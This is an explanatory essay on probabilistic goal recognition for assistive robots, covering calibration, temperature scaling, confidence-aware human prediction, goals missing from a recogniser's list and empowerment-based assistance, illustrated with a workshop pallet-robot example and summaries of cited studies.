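In a smaller test, WoRD was right 93% of the time with two candidate goals, and its average confidence in its leading goal was 0.91. When Anschel and Keren added six irrelevant goals, accuracy fell to 75% and average confidence to 0.60. The Kalman filters stayed fully certain. Listing more goals could therefore make a considerate agent that uses WoRD more cautious, though the agent would also walk further.

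### Testing by consequences

None of these measures reflects how the agent uses the probabilities. A more direct test is to give the recogniser's output to the robot, let it choose where to put the pallet, and add up the effects on the people.

Suppose two recognisers each name the right machine 55% of the time, and name the kiln and the lathe equally often. One always reports 95% confidence and the other 55%. The first always sends the robot to a door. When it is right, the penalty is 1 at the lathe door and 0 at the kiln door, or 0.5 on average. When it is wrong, the average penalty is 10.5, so the overall average is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 10.5 = 5.0. The second keeps p between 0.4 and 0.7, so the robot always goes to the yard, for a penalty of 4. The table also includes two recognisers that are right 90% of the time.

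| Right | Reported confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Average total cost | People without the option they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 95% | 0.40 | 0.82 | 5.0 | 45% |
| 55% | 55% | 0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 90% | 58% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 4.0 | 0% |

Top-1 accuracy doesn't distinguish the first two rows, although one of those recognisers leaves nearly half of all visitors without the machine they came for. The recogniser in the last row is too uncertain, so the robot walks to the yard every time, even though it could safely use a door for nine visitors in ten. The average cost doesn't show how much falls on the visitors and how much on the robot. The third recogniser has the lowest average, but the robot's shorter walk leaves one visitor in ten with a blocked machine. A designer who finds that unacceptable can raise α or set a limit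 on the last column.

The test can also use the robot's own expectations as a check. With the first recogniser, the robot expects an average cost of 1.0 and gets 5.0. It expects to block 5% of people and blocks 45%. A gap this large shows up quickly, because a recogniser that was right 95% of the time would have only about a one in a thousand chance of making four or more mistakes in ten visits. Telling a recogniser that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time would take well over a hundred visits.

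The records for such a test should come from visits when nothing blocked anyone's way, because a blocked door changes where people end up. The result also holds only for the stakes used in the test. If the penalty for a blocked machine were 2 instead of 10, the overconfident recogniser would average 1.4 and the calibrated one 1.0, and few designers would notice the difference.

### Benchmarks in which everyone walks the same way

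A recogniser can pass all these tests and still be overconfident in use if the test data are too uniform. Abdelwahed and colleagues found this flaw in the standard goal recognition data. Nearly all recent methods use the problems that Ramírez and Geffner published or a later set derived from them, and planning software generated the observed behaviour in both. A goal usually has many good plans, but the data contain only the one the planner found, and planners that search in similar ways favour similar plans.

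Suppose there are four equally short routes to the kiln, and the planner always returns the one that passes X. In the planner's data, everybody who wants the kiln passes X, and so do 12% of the people who want the lathe. A recogniser that learns from these frequencies puts p at 0.89 when it sees someone pass X, and the robot blocks the lathe. Real visitors choose among the four routes, so only a quarter of those who want the kiln pass X. The right value of p is 0.68, and the robot should put the pallet in the yard. Testing the recogniser on more data from the same planner would not reveal the error, because 0.89 is calibrated for that data.

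To remove the bias, Abdelwahed and colleagues used a planner that returns several of the best plans instead of one. They generated five plans per goal with it, tested the landmark recogniser on them, and called the share it got right the Version Coverage Score. The table shows the recogniser's precision when it gets credit for a goal only if it gets a minimum number of the five plans right.

| Versions it must get right | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | 100% seen |
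|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 57% | 90% | 95% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 31% | 80% | 95% |
| All 5 | 13% | 54% | 93% |

Part of this fall would happen without any bias, because a recogniser that solved each version 80% of the time, independently, would solve all five only 33% of the time. Still, the table shows that the recogniser's success with one plan for a goal is a poor guide to success with another, at least while much of the behaviour is hidden.

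The accuracy figures in the same study look much better but are less informative. On the old data, the recogniser's accuracy was 85% with a tenth of the actions visible. On the new data, it was 76% even when all five versions had to be right. This measure credits the recogniser for every goal it correctly rejects. With 20 candidate goals, a recogniser that names one wrong goal and misses the right one still scores 90%.

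### Softening the posterior

When a recogniser is overconfident, the simplest fix is *temperature scaling*. It raises every probability to the power 1 ÷ T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The designer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a fresh set of labelled visits.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature T always increases a classifier's uncertainty, in a broad sense, and never changes which goal ranks first. Raising T also leaves a probability of zero at zero. The table shows the effect of T = 2 on several of the pallet robot's faulty beliefs and on one sound belief.

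| Belief | p before | p after | Where the pallet goes after softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software counted the detour twice (β = 0.3) | 0.77 | 0.65 | Yard, correctly |
| β set to 1 when it should be 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | Lathe door, still wrong |
| Resampling deleted the lathe | 1.00 | 1.00 | Lathe door, still wrong |
| Programmer reversed the sign of Δ (true p 0.88) | 0.12 | 0.27 | Kiln door, still wrong |
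| Sound prior, no evidence yet | 0.80 | 0.67 | Yard, one step worse than the lathe door |

Halving removes the double counting completely here because everything was counted exactly twice. With the second belief, the robot's decision would change only at a T of about 2.4. As the last row shows, softening has the side effect of weakening everything that went into the posterior, including good knowledge about who usually visits.

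Fitting the temperature T can go wrong. If the recogniser makes no mistakes on the labelled visits, as can happen with only a handful of easy ones, the loss keeps falling as T drops. The fitted probabilities then go to 0 and 1, and the repair makes the robot completely certain. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above.

Dogah also found that T came out too low when he fitted it in the usual way, with a single correct label per example. He compared it with the T that best matched the spread of people's answers, using images labelled by about 51 people each and sentence pairs judged by 100 people each. The T that matched people's answers was higher in all nine combinations of model and data, about 1.3 times as high for the images and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for the sentence pairs. Isotonic regression, a more flexible repair that learns a rising curve from stated to actual frequencies,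 had the same fault.

Those models are small by current standards, and on one set of sentences they were right only about half the time. The sentence pairs were also unusually ambiguous, which probably explains part of the gap. A person has a definite goal, whereas an ambiguous question may have no single right answer, but the person's path can leave the goal just as unclear. If most of the labelled moments come late in people's routes, when the goal is obvious, the fitted T will be too low for the shared corridor. The designer should fit T on the moments when the robot has to decide.

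*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) combines these repairs in a system that helps a person steer a cursor to one of several targets. The designers fitted the system's settings on 1,968 cursor paths with known targets, then corrected its confidence with isotonic regression. They also averaged the goal probabilities over time so that one movement can't change them much.

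### Watching how well the model fits

A fixed T softens every belief equally, even those about people whose behaviour the recogniser models well. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that adjusts its confidence as it observes a person. The paper treats β as a measure of how well the robot's model currently explains the person's behaviour. The robot keeps probabilities for about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule after every movement. Low values become more probable when the person does something that is wasteful under the model. Between updates, the probabilities drift slowly back towards equal, so old behaviour counts for less.

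Suppose the workshop robot starts with even odds that β is 0.3 or 1. After the person passes X, p is the average of 0.65 and 0.88, or 0.76, and the robot would use the lathe door. If the person then makes a pointless move that adds two steps to both routes, a β of 0.3 becomes more likely and p falls to 0.70, just above the threshold. A second such move lowers p to 0.67, and the robot goes to the yard. Masters and Sardina's rationality measure has a similar effect, but it gives a single value of β rather than a range.

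Fisac and colleagues tested the method with a small flying robot that had to cross a room without coming close to a walking person. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulation. The comparison robots used a fixed β of either 0.05 (almost no trust in the model) or 10 (almost complete trust).

| What the robot didn't know | Distance kept from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
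| Nothing; the person walked straight to a known goal | About the same for all three | About the same |
| A coffee spill that the person walked around | Adaptive robot kept further away | Adaptive robot was faster |
| The last of the person's three destinations | About the same for all three | Adaptive robot was several seconds faster |

The adaptive robot did best in the second row, where it was both safer and quicker. In the third, it saved time but gained no distance. The two fixed β values are extreme, and Fisac and colleagues did not compare their robot with one whose fixed β fitted people well. The walkers were also replayed recordings, so they couldn't react to the robot.

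Later work extends the idea. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) jointly estimates a person's goal and how closely they follow it, and allows the goal to change between observations. Allowing changes also prevents a goal from being ruled out permanently, because its probability can rise from zero at the next step if the model gives people some chance of switching to it. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up the calculations with specialized hardware.

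For a considerate agent, the main limit is that β falls only when behaviour fits none of the listed goals. In the example, passing X gives no evidence about β, because it is efficient for the kiln and wasteful for the lathe, and the two cancel out. Somebody who walks past X only to see whether the kiln is free looks like a potter taking an efficient route to it. The robot's confidence in its model stays the same or rises, and it puts the pallet in front of the lathe. A low β doesn't guarantee caution either, since it only returns the robot's belief to its prior.

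## Allowing for goals that are not on the list

So far, every probability has been assigned to a goal on a list that a designer wrote. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among those goals, whatever the person does. A recogniser that is perfectly calibrated for people who want the kiln or the lathe can therefore still mislead the robot about somebody who has come for their bicycle, if that goal is not on the list.

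### How rescaling hides a missing goal

Bayes' rule multiplies each listed goal's prior probability by the likelihood of the observed actions given that goal, then divides by the sum of these products. The division discards the size of the sum, which is the one number that shows whether any listed goal fits the actions.

Suppose a potter and a cyclist come into the workshop. The potter passes point X, as before. The cyclist takes a route to the bicycle shed that would add 8 steps to a trip to the kiln and 10 to a trip to the lathe. The priors are equal and β is 1.

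| Visitor | Likelihood if they want the kiln | Likelihood if they want the lathe | Sum of prior × likelihood | p (kiln) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potter passing X | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Cyclist on the way to the shed | 0.0003 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.88 |

The cyclist's route is a very poor way to reach either machine, but it is about seven times as likely if the goal is the kiln as if it is the lathe. The potter's route has the same ratio, so the robot gives the kiln a probability p of 0.88 for both people and blocks the lathe in both cases.

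A simple repair is to add "something else" to the list of goals and give it a likelihood of one half for any behaviour, the value that Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives when β is 0. With a prior of 1%, the probability of "something else" stays at 1% for the potter and rises to 96% for the cyclist. The robot can then tell that the cyclist's goal is probably not on its list, but it still doesn't know which place to keep clear.

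In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) showed the effect of a missing goal, using a simulated robot arm that a person steers by keyboard with the robot's help. The robot's list contained two goals. When they gave it an ideal path to a third, the probability it assigned to one of the two soon rose to 1. A robot that took more control as this probability rose would have completely overridden the person.

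### Removing the true goal and padding the list

Anschel and Keren tested how WoRD and three of its competitors behave when the true goal is missing from the list. A person walks around an obstacle to one of two goals. The researchers deleted that goal and left the other one, along with two places off the path. The table covers 200 walks and gives each recogniser's confidence in its leading goal at the last step. Every listed goal is wrong, so lower confidence is better.

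| Recogniser | Average confidence in the leading goal | Walks with confidence of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| WoRD | 0.80 | 3% |
| Particle filter | 0.82 | 38% |
| Distance and direction | 0.98 | 95% |
| Kalman filters | 1.00 | 100% |

The Kalman filters use one expected path per goal and assign almost no likelihood to walks far from it. When every goal's likelihood is close to zero, rescaling the likelihoods to sum to one gives nearly all the probability to the goal that fits least badly. WoRD compares the walk with a range of learned paths, so its likelihoods differ less sharply between goals.

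Anschel and Keren's description of WoRD as degrading towards uncertainty here seems generous. A completely uncertain recogniser would give each of the three goals 0.33. Since only 3% of walks reached 0.9, an average confidence of 0.80 means that confidence was above 0.7 in nearly half of them or more. A pallet robot that gives the kiln 0.80 puts its pallet in front of the lathe, so a person who wanted a first-aid box in the lathe room can't get to it.

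A longer list would cover more goals, but it can also make recognition less accurate. Adding six irrelevant goals cut WoRD's accuracy from 93% to 75% and raised its confident-and-wrong rate from zero to 30%. Adding just two cut its accuracy to 82% and raised the rate to 24%. These confident-and-wrong rates are impossibly high given the reported accuracy, as are some of those at the roundabouts, so only their direction is informative. Elhadad and colleagues found a similar decline in their test with wasteful paths, where the cloning version of their method, after 30% of the path, had a perfect F1 score with two or four candidate goals but 0.84 with six.

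### When the careful choice blocks the shed

Suppose the person who has just come in wants their bicycle, but the robot lists only the kiln and the lathe as possible goals, with p at 0.5. It chooses its careful option, taking the pallet to the yard, and expects a total loss of 4. But the bicycle shed is in the yard, so the cyclist loses 10 and the true total is 14.

| Robot's list and rule | Where the pallet goes | Cost if the person wants the kiln | Cost if they want the lathe | Cost if they want the shed |
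|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiln and lathe, expected-value rule | Yard | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Shed added at 10%, expected-value rule | Kiln door | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shed added at any probability, worst-case rule | Depot | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the second row, the kiln and the lathe each have a probability of 45%. The kiln door then has an expected cost of 4.5, the yard 5, the lathe door 5.5 and the depot 7. Under the worst-case rule, the yard now scores 14 and the depot has the lowest score, 7.

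In the second row, listing the shed protects the cyclist, but the robot now blocks 45 visitors in 100 instead of 10, which may not be what the designer hoped for. The robot does this to save itself four steps per visit, and because the caring coefficient α is 1, those steps count as much as the visitors' losses. With α at 2, the robot stays in the yard when the shed's probability is 10% and moves to the depot once that probability passes 15%, provided the other two goals remain equally likely. With α below 1.6, the robot never moves to the depot under the expected-value rule, whatever probabilities it assigns to the three goals.

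A missing goal also undermines the advice to soften an overconfident belief. Masters and Sardina's remedy scores each goal as e^(−β × extra steps) and lowers β when behaviour is wasteful for every listed goal. If both machines are 10 steps from the entrance, it would lower β to about 0.31 for the cyclist on the roundabout route. The kiln's score would then be about 1.85 times the lathe's, so p would fall from 0.88 to 0.65. The overconfident robot would have used the lathe door without inconveniencing the cyclist, whereas the more cautious one goes to the yard.

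### Noticing that no listed goal fits

A robot can check whether any of its goals explains a person's behaviour, and do less when none does, without guessing what the missing goal is. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) develops this method for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. In the paper's example, a person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot's model includes distance from the table and not distance from people. The push also moves the cup the arm is carrying closer to the table, so an ordinary learning method concludes that the person wants the cup lower and keeps it there.

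Their method asks how efficient the push was. If the person had wanted the cup lower, they could have pushed straight down with less effort. The robot computes:

confidence = k ÷ (2 × (effort of the push − least effort with the same effect on the known features))

Here k is the number of directions in which the push can act, and effort is the squared size of the force. For a k of 7 and a push with an effort of 10, the confidence is 3.5 if the least effort needed was 9. If an effort of 3 would have been enough, the confidence is 0.5, which suggests that the person was correcting something else. The robot then uses labelled examples to turn this confidence into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows about, and learns from the push in proportion to that probability.

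Twelve people tested the method by correcting a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot's model included the feature they were correcting, the new method did as well as the old one. When it didn't, the new method ended up significantly closer to the behaviour they had been asked to teach, and they reported less unwanted learning. Ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it what the person wants, and participants did not rate the new method better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

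In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to complete demonstrations and called the measure *situational confidence*. The robot holds a joint belief over what the person wants and over β, so a low β for every listed objective is a sign that the right one is missing. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, an objective the robot's model included, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right objective. When they kept it away from their own bodies, an objective the model left out, the belief spread over all the objectives at the lowest values of β.

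The method fails when a listed goal happens to fit behavior that was aimed at an unlisted one. From a different starting position, some people who were keeping the robot away from their own bodies also kept it well clear of the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. Others took a short path past the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed low. In the workshop, if the way to the shed runs through X, a cyclist looks just like a potter until their routes part. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the list of objectives grows, since a longer list is more likely to include something that fits by accident. Adding goals to the list therefore also makes a missing goal harder to detect.

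The robot can also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognize a goal that is on its list. Its model included distance from the table and scored it along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to table height at once. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration fitted the model poorly, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the objective with reasonable confidence.

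### What doing less means for a pallet

Bobu and colleagues suggest several responses to low confidence, depending on the setting. A robot working jointly with a person can stop and ask. A robot that a person occasionally corrects can discard the correction and carry on. A robot that plans over its whole belief will fall back on its prior.

Zurek and colleagues add handing back control. For each goal, their method, called CASA, estimates:

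confidence = (time steps so far × number of controls) ÷ (2 × extra cost of the person's path)

The extra cost is measured against the best path to that goal, and dividing by time allows for the small errors that build up over a long path. The person's share of control is 1 ÷ confidence, with a maximum of 1. A confidence of 4 gives the person a quarter of the control, and any confidence below 1 gives them all of it.

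Eleven people steered the simulated arm without help, with CASA, and with an older method that gives the robot more control as the arm nears its predicted goal. When the goal was on the list, CASA did about as well as the older method, and both took less effort than steering alone. For an unlisted goal, and for the unlisted task of pouring from a cup, CASA led to significantly less error and effort than the older method and did about as well as no help. The older method produced the smoothest movements on the pouring task, apparently because it pulled people to the wrong place and kept them from pouring.

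Most of these responses don't work for the pallet, because the robot has no control to hand back and has to put the pallet somewhere. If it falls back on a prior of 0.5, it puts the pallet in the yard, in front of the shed. Asking the person where they are going would work if they are close enough to hear. Otherwise, when its confidence is low, the robot could switch to the worst-case rule and apply it to every door and path the pallet might block, whether or not it can name a goal behind them. It would then take the pallet to the depot, at a cost of 7. If it did this because of a false alarm about a potter, it would waste six steps compared with using the lathe door.

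False alarms are likely. Zurek and colleagues warn that a user with a listed goal can look like someone with a new one if their actions are extremely noisy. The pallet robot would make the same mistake about a potter who wanders about while talking on the phone.

### Proposing goals along the way

A designer can also do without a fixed list of goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) observe that people who see a friend walk to the kitchen think of a snack or tea without considering every possible goal. Their method relies on which steps tend to go together, so it can easily guess that somebody who has boiled a kettle is making tea.

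One method for inferring goals without a fixed list was tested on a game in which somebody stacks lettered blocks and onlookers guess the word. Earlier versions of the game gave the onlookers 5 to 20 candidate words. Here the answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. The method extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search and reweights and resamples its guesses in much the same way, but it generates them differently. After each move, it takes a partly built word and uses the statistics of English spelling to propose a few ways to finish it. It weights each proposal by how common the word is and how well it explains all the moves so far, and corrects for how likely it was to be proposed.

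If somebody puts "i" on top of "nk", "pink" is a natural guess at the word they want. If they then put "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" still completes "ink", but nobody who wanted to spell it would cover the "p". The method therefore drops "pink", while a method that only completes words would keep it.

One hundred people each played 8 of 16 rounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the guesses using an overlap score, in which 1 means identical. The method scored about 0.35 against people's guesses while tracking only two words at a time. Exact Bayesian inference over the whole dictionary scored 0.31, and two halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other. The method was about as accurate as exact inference and used a small fraction of the computation, but neither was accurate in absolute terms. Averaged over the rounds, the method gave the true word a probability of 0.15 with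 two guesses and 0.18 with ten.

Given those numbers, the method is probably better used to add goals to a list than to replace one. A method that tracks two guesses gives every other goal a probability of zero, so even the worst-case rule would protect only two goals at a time. Unlike a fixed list, though, the method can bring a goal back when a later action suggests it. If the robot has seen people take the pump off the shelf and then go out to the shed, it could add the shed when somebody reaches for the pump, before they head for the yard.

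Such cues can also mislead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed some rounds so that the first few moves spelled the start of a wrong word. In one round, both people and the method still gave weight to "atom" and "custom" after the moves had stopped supporting them. Similarly, a woodturner who borrows the pump to blow dust off the lathe would lead the robot to protect the shed for a while. The method also relied on a dictionary, so it could not have given any weight to a word the dictionary lacked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to use large language models to find out which steps go together in workshops and kitchens.

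### Recognisers that accept new goals

Once the robot or its designer discovers that people use the shed, the recogniser has to be able to score it as a possible goal. *ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) defines goal recognition with lists of goals that change over time. In its example, a researcher has a day off from a conference in Massachusetts. An observer first wants to know which town the researcher will visit, then which attraction in that town, and finally which exhibition in the museum. The streets and the ways of moving stay the same, but each stage has its own list of goals.

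Many recognisers that learn by trial and error train a separate model for each goal, so each new goal requires more training. Shamir and colleagues divide the work into learning the environment, adapting to a new list of goals and recognising a goal from behaviour. They train models for a few base goals and build the model for a new goal by blending them, giving more weight to base goals that lie in a similar direction. They demonstrated this only in a simple grid without obstacles. This blending would probably work less well in a workshop, where two neighbouring rooms can have doors on opposite sides.

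Newer recognisers handle the problem better. In *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025) published a shared set of tests in which the list of goals changes after training. They judge that four of their six recognisers can adapt to new goals in practice. The other two train a separate model for each goal. WoRD takes a goal's coordinates as input, so its designers could add and remove goals without retraining it. To add the shed as a goal, Elhadad and colleagues' cloning method would need about seven recorded trips there.

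All of these methods rely on somebody else to supply the new goal. Zurek and colleagues instead have the robot arm give back control when its confidence is low for every listed goal, ask for demonstrations and learn the new task from them. After five demonstrations per task, people needed less effort with the robot's help than without it. Their movements also became more efficient in the pouring task, but the error didn't improve for the simple new goal.

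The pallet robot would also need demonstrations, recorded on visits when nothing is in the way. If it always leaves its pallets in the yard, it never records a trip to the shed.

### Keeping places reachable without inferring goals

Another way to avoid missing goals is not to infer goals at all. Alamdari and colleagues cite *AvE* (2020), by Yuqing Du and others, which describes an assistant that works this way. It tries to increase a person's *empowerment*, their ability to affect their surroundings through their actions. For instance, it clears obstacles so that people can get wherever they are going, rather than carrying them there. However, it doesn't outperform an assistant that knows the person's goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops the approach further, but its experiments used simulated people.

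The main objection is that such an agent may protect states that nobody cares about. A pallet robot that keeps every place reachable always goes to the depot, which takes three extra steps. Those steps are worthwhile if people keep bicycles in the shed, but wasted on every trip if the shed has stood empty for years.

Weighing the places against one another doesn't solve this unless the robot has some idea of what people want. Suppose it treats the kiln, the lathe and the shed as equally important. The kiln door then has an expected cost of 3.3, the lowest of the four, so the robot leaves the pallet there even when somebody is walking up with a tray of pots. If a goal recogniser had given the kiln a probability of 0.88, the robot would have used the lathe door instead.

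*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes the related risk that empowerment can conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal closes off other possibilities. For example, a potter who fires their last clay can no longer make anything else from it, so an assistant that aimed only to preserve the potter's options would have a reason to keep the clay out of the kiln.

The agent must also know whose empowerment counts. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* by default treats everyone other than the agent as a single person, and notes that a designer could easily choose one individual instead. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves only one user. In one set of simulated rooms, a box traps the bystander in a corner. The user's goal never appears in that corner, so the assistant learns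 to leave the box where it is.

The bystander had less control over their surroundings when the assistant was trained either to infer the user's goal or to increase the user's empowerment than when it moved at random. In this case, the goal-inferring assistant did more harm than the empowerment assistant because its objective gave it no reason to consider the corner. The empowerment assistant was rewarded for the user's control over future states, and those included the corner.
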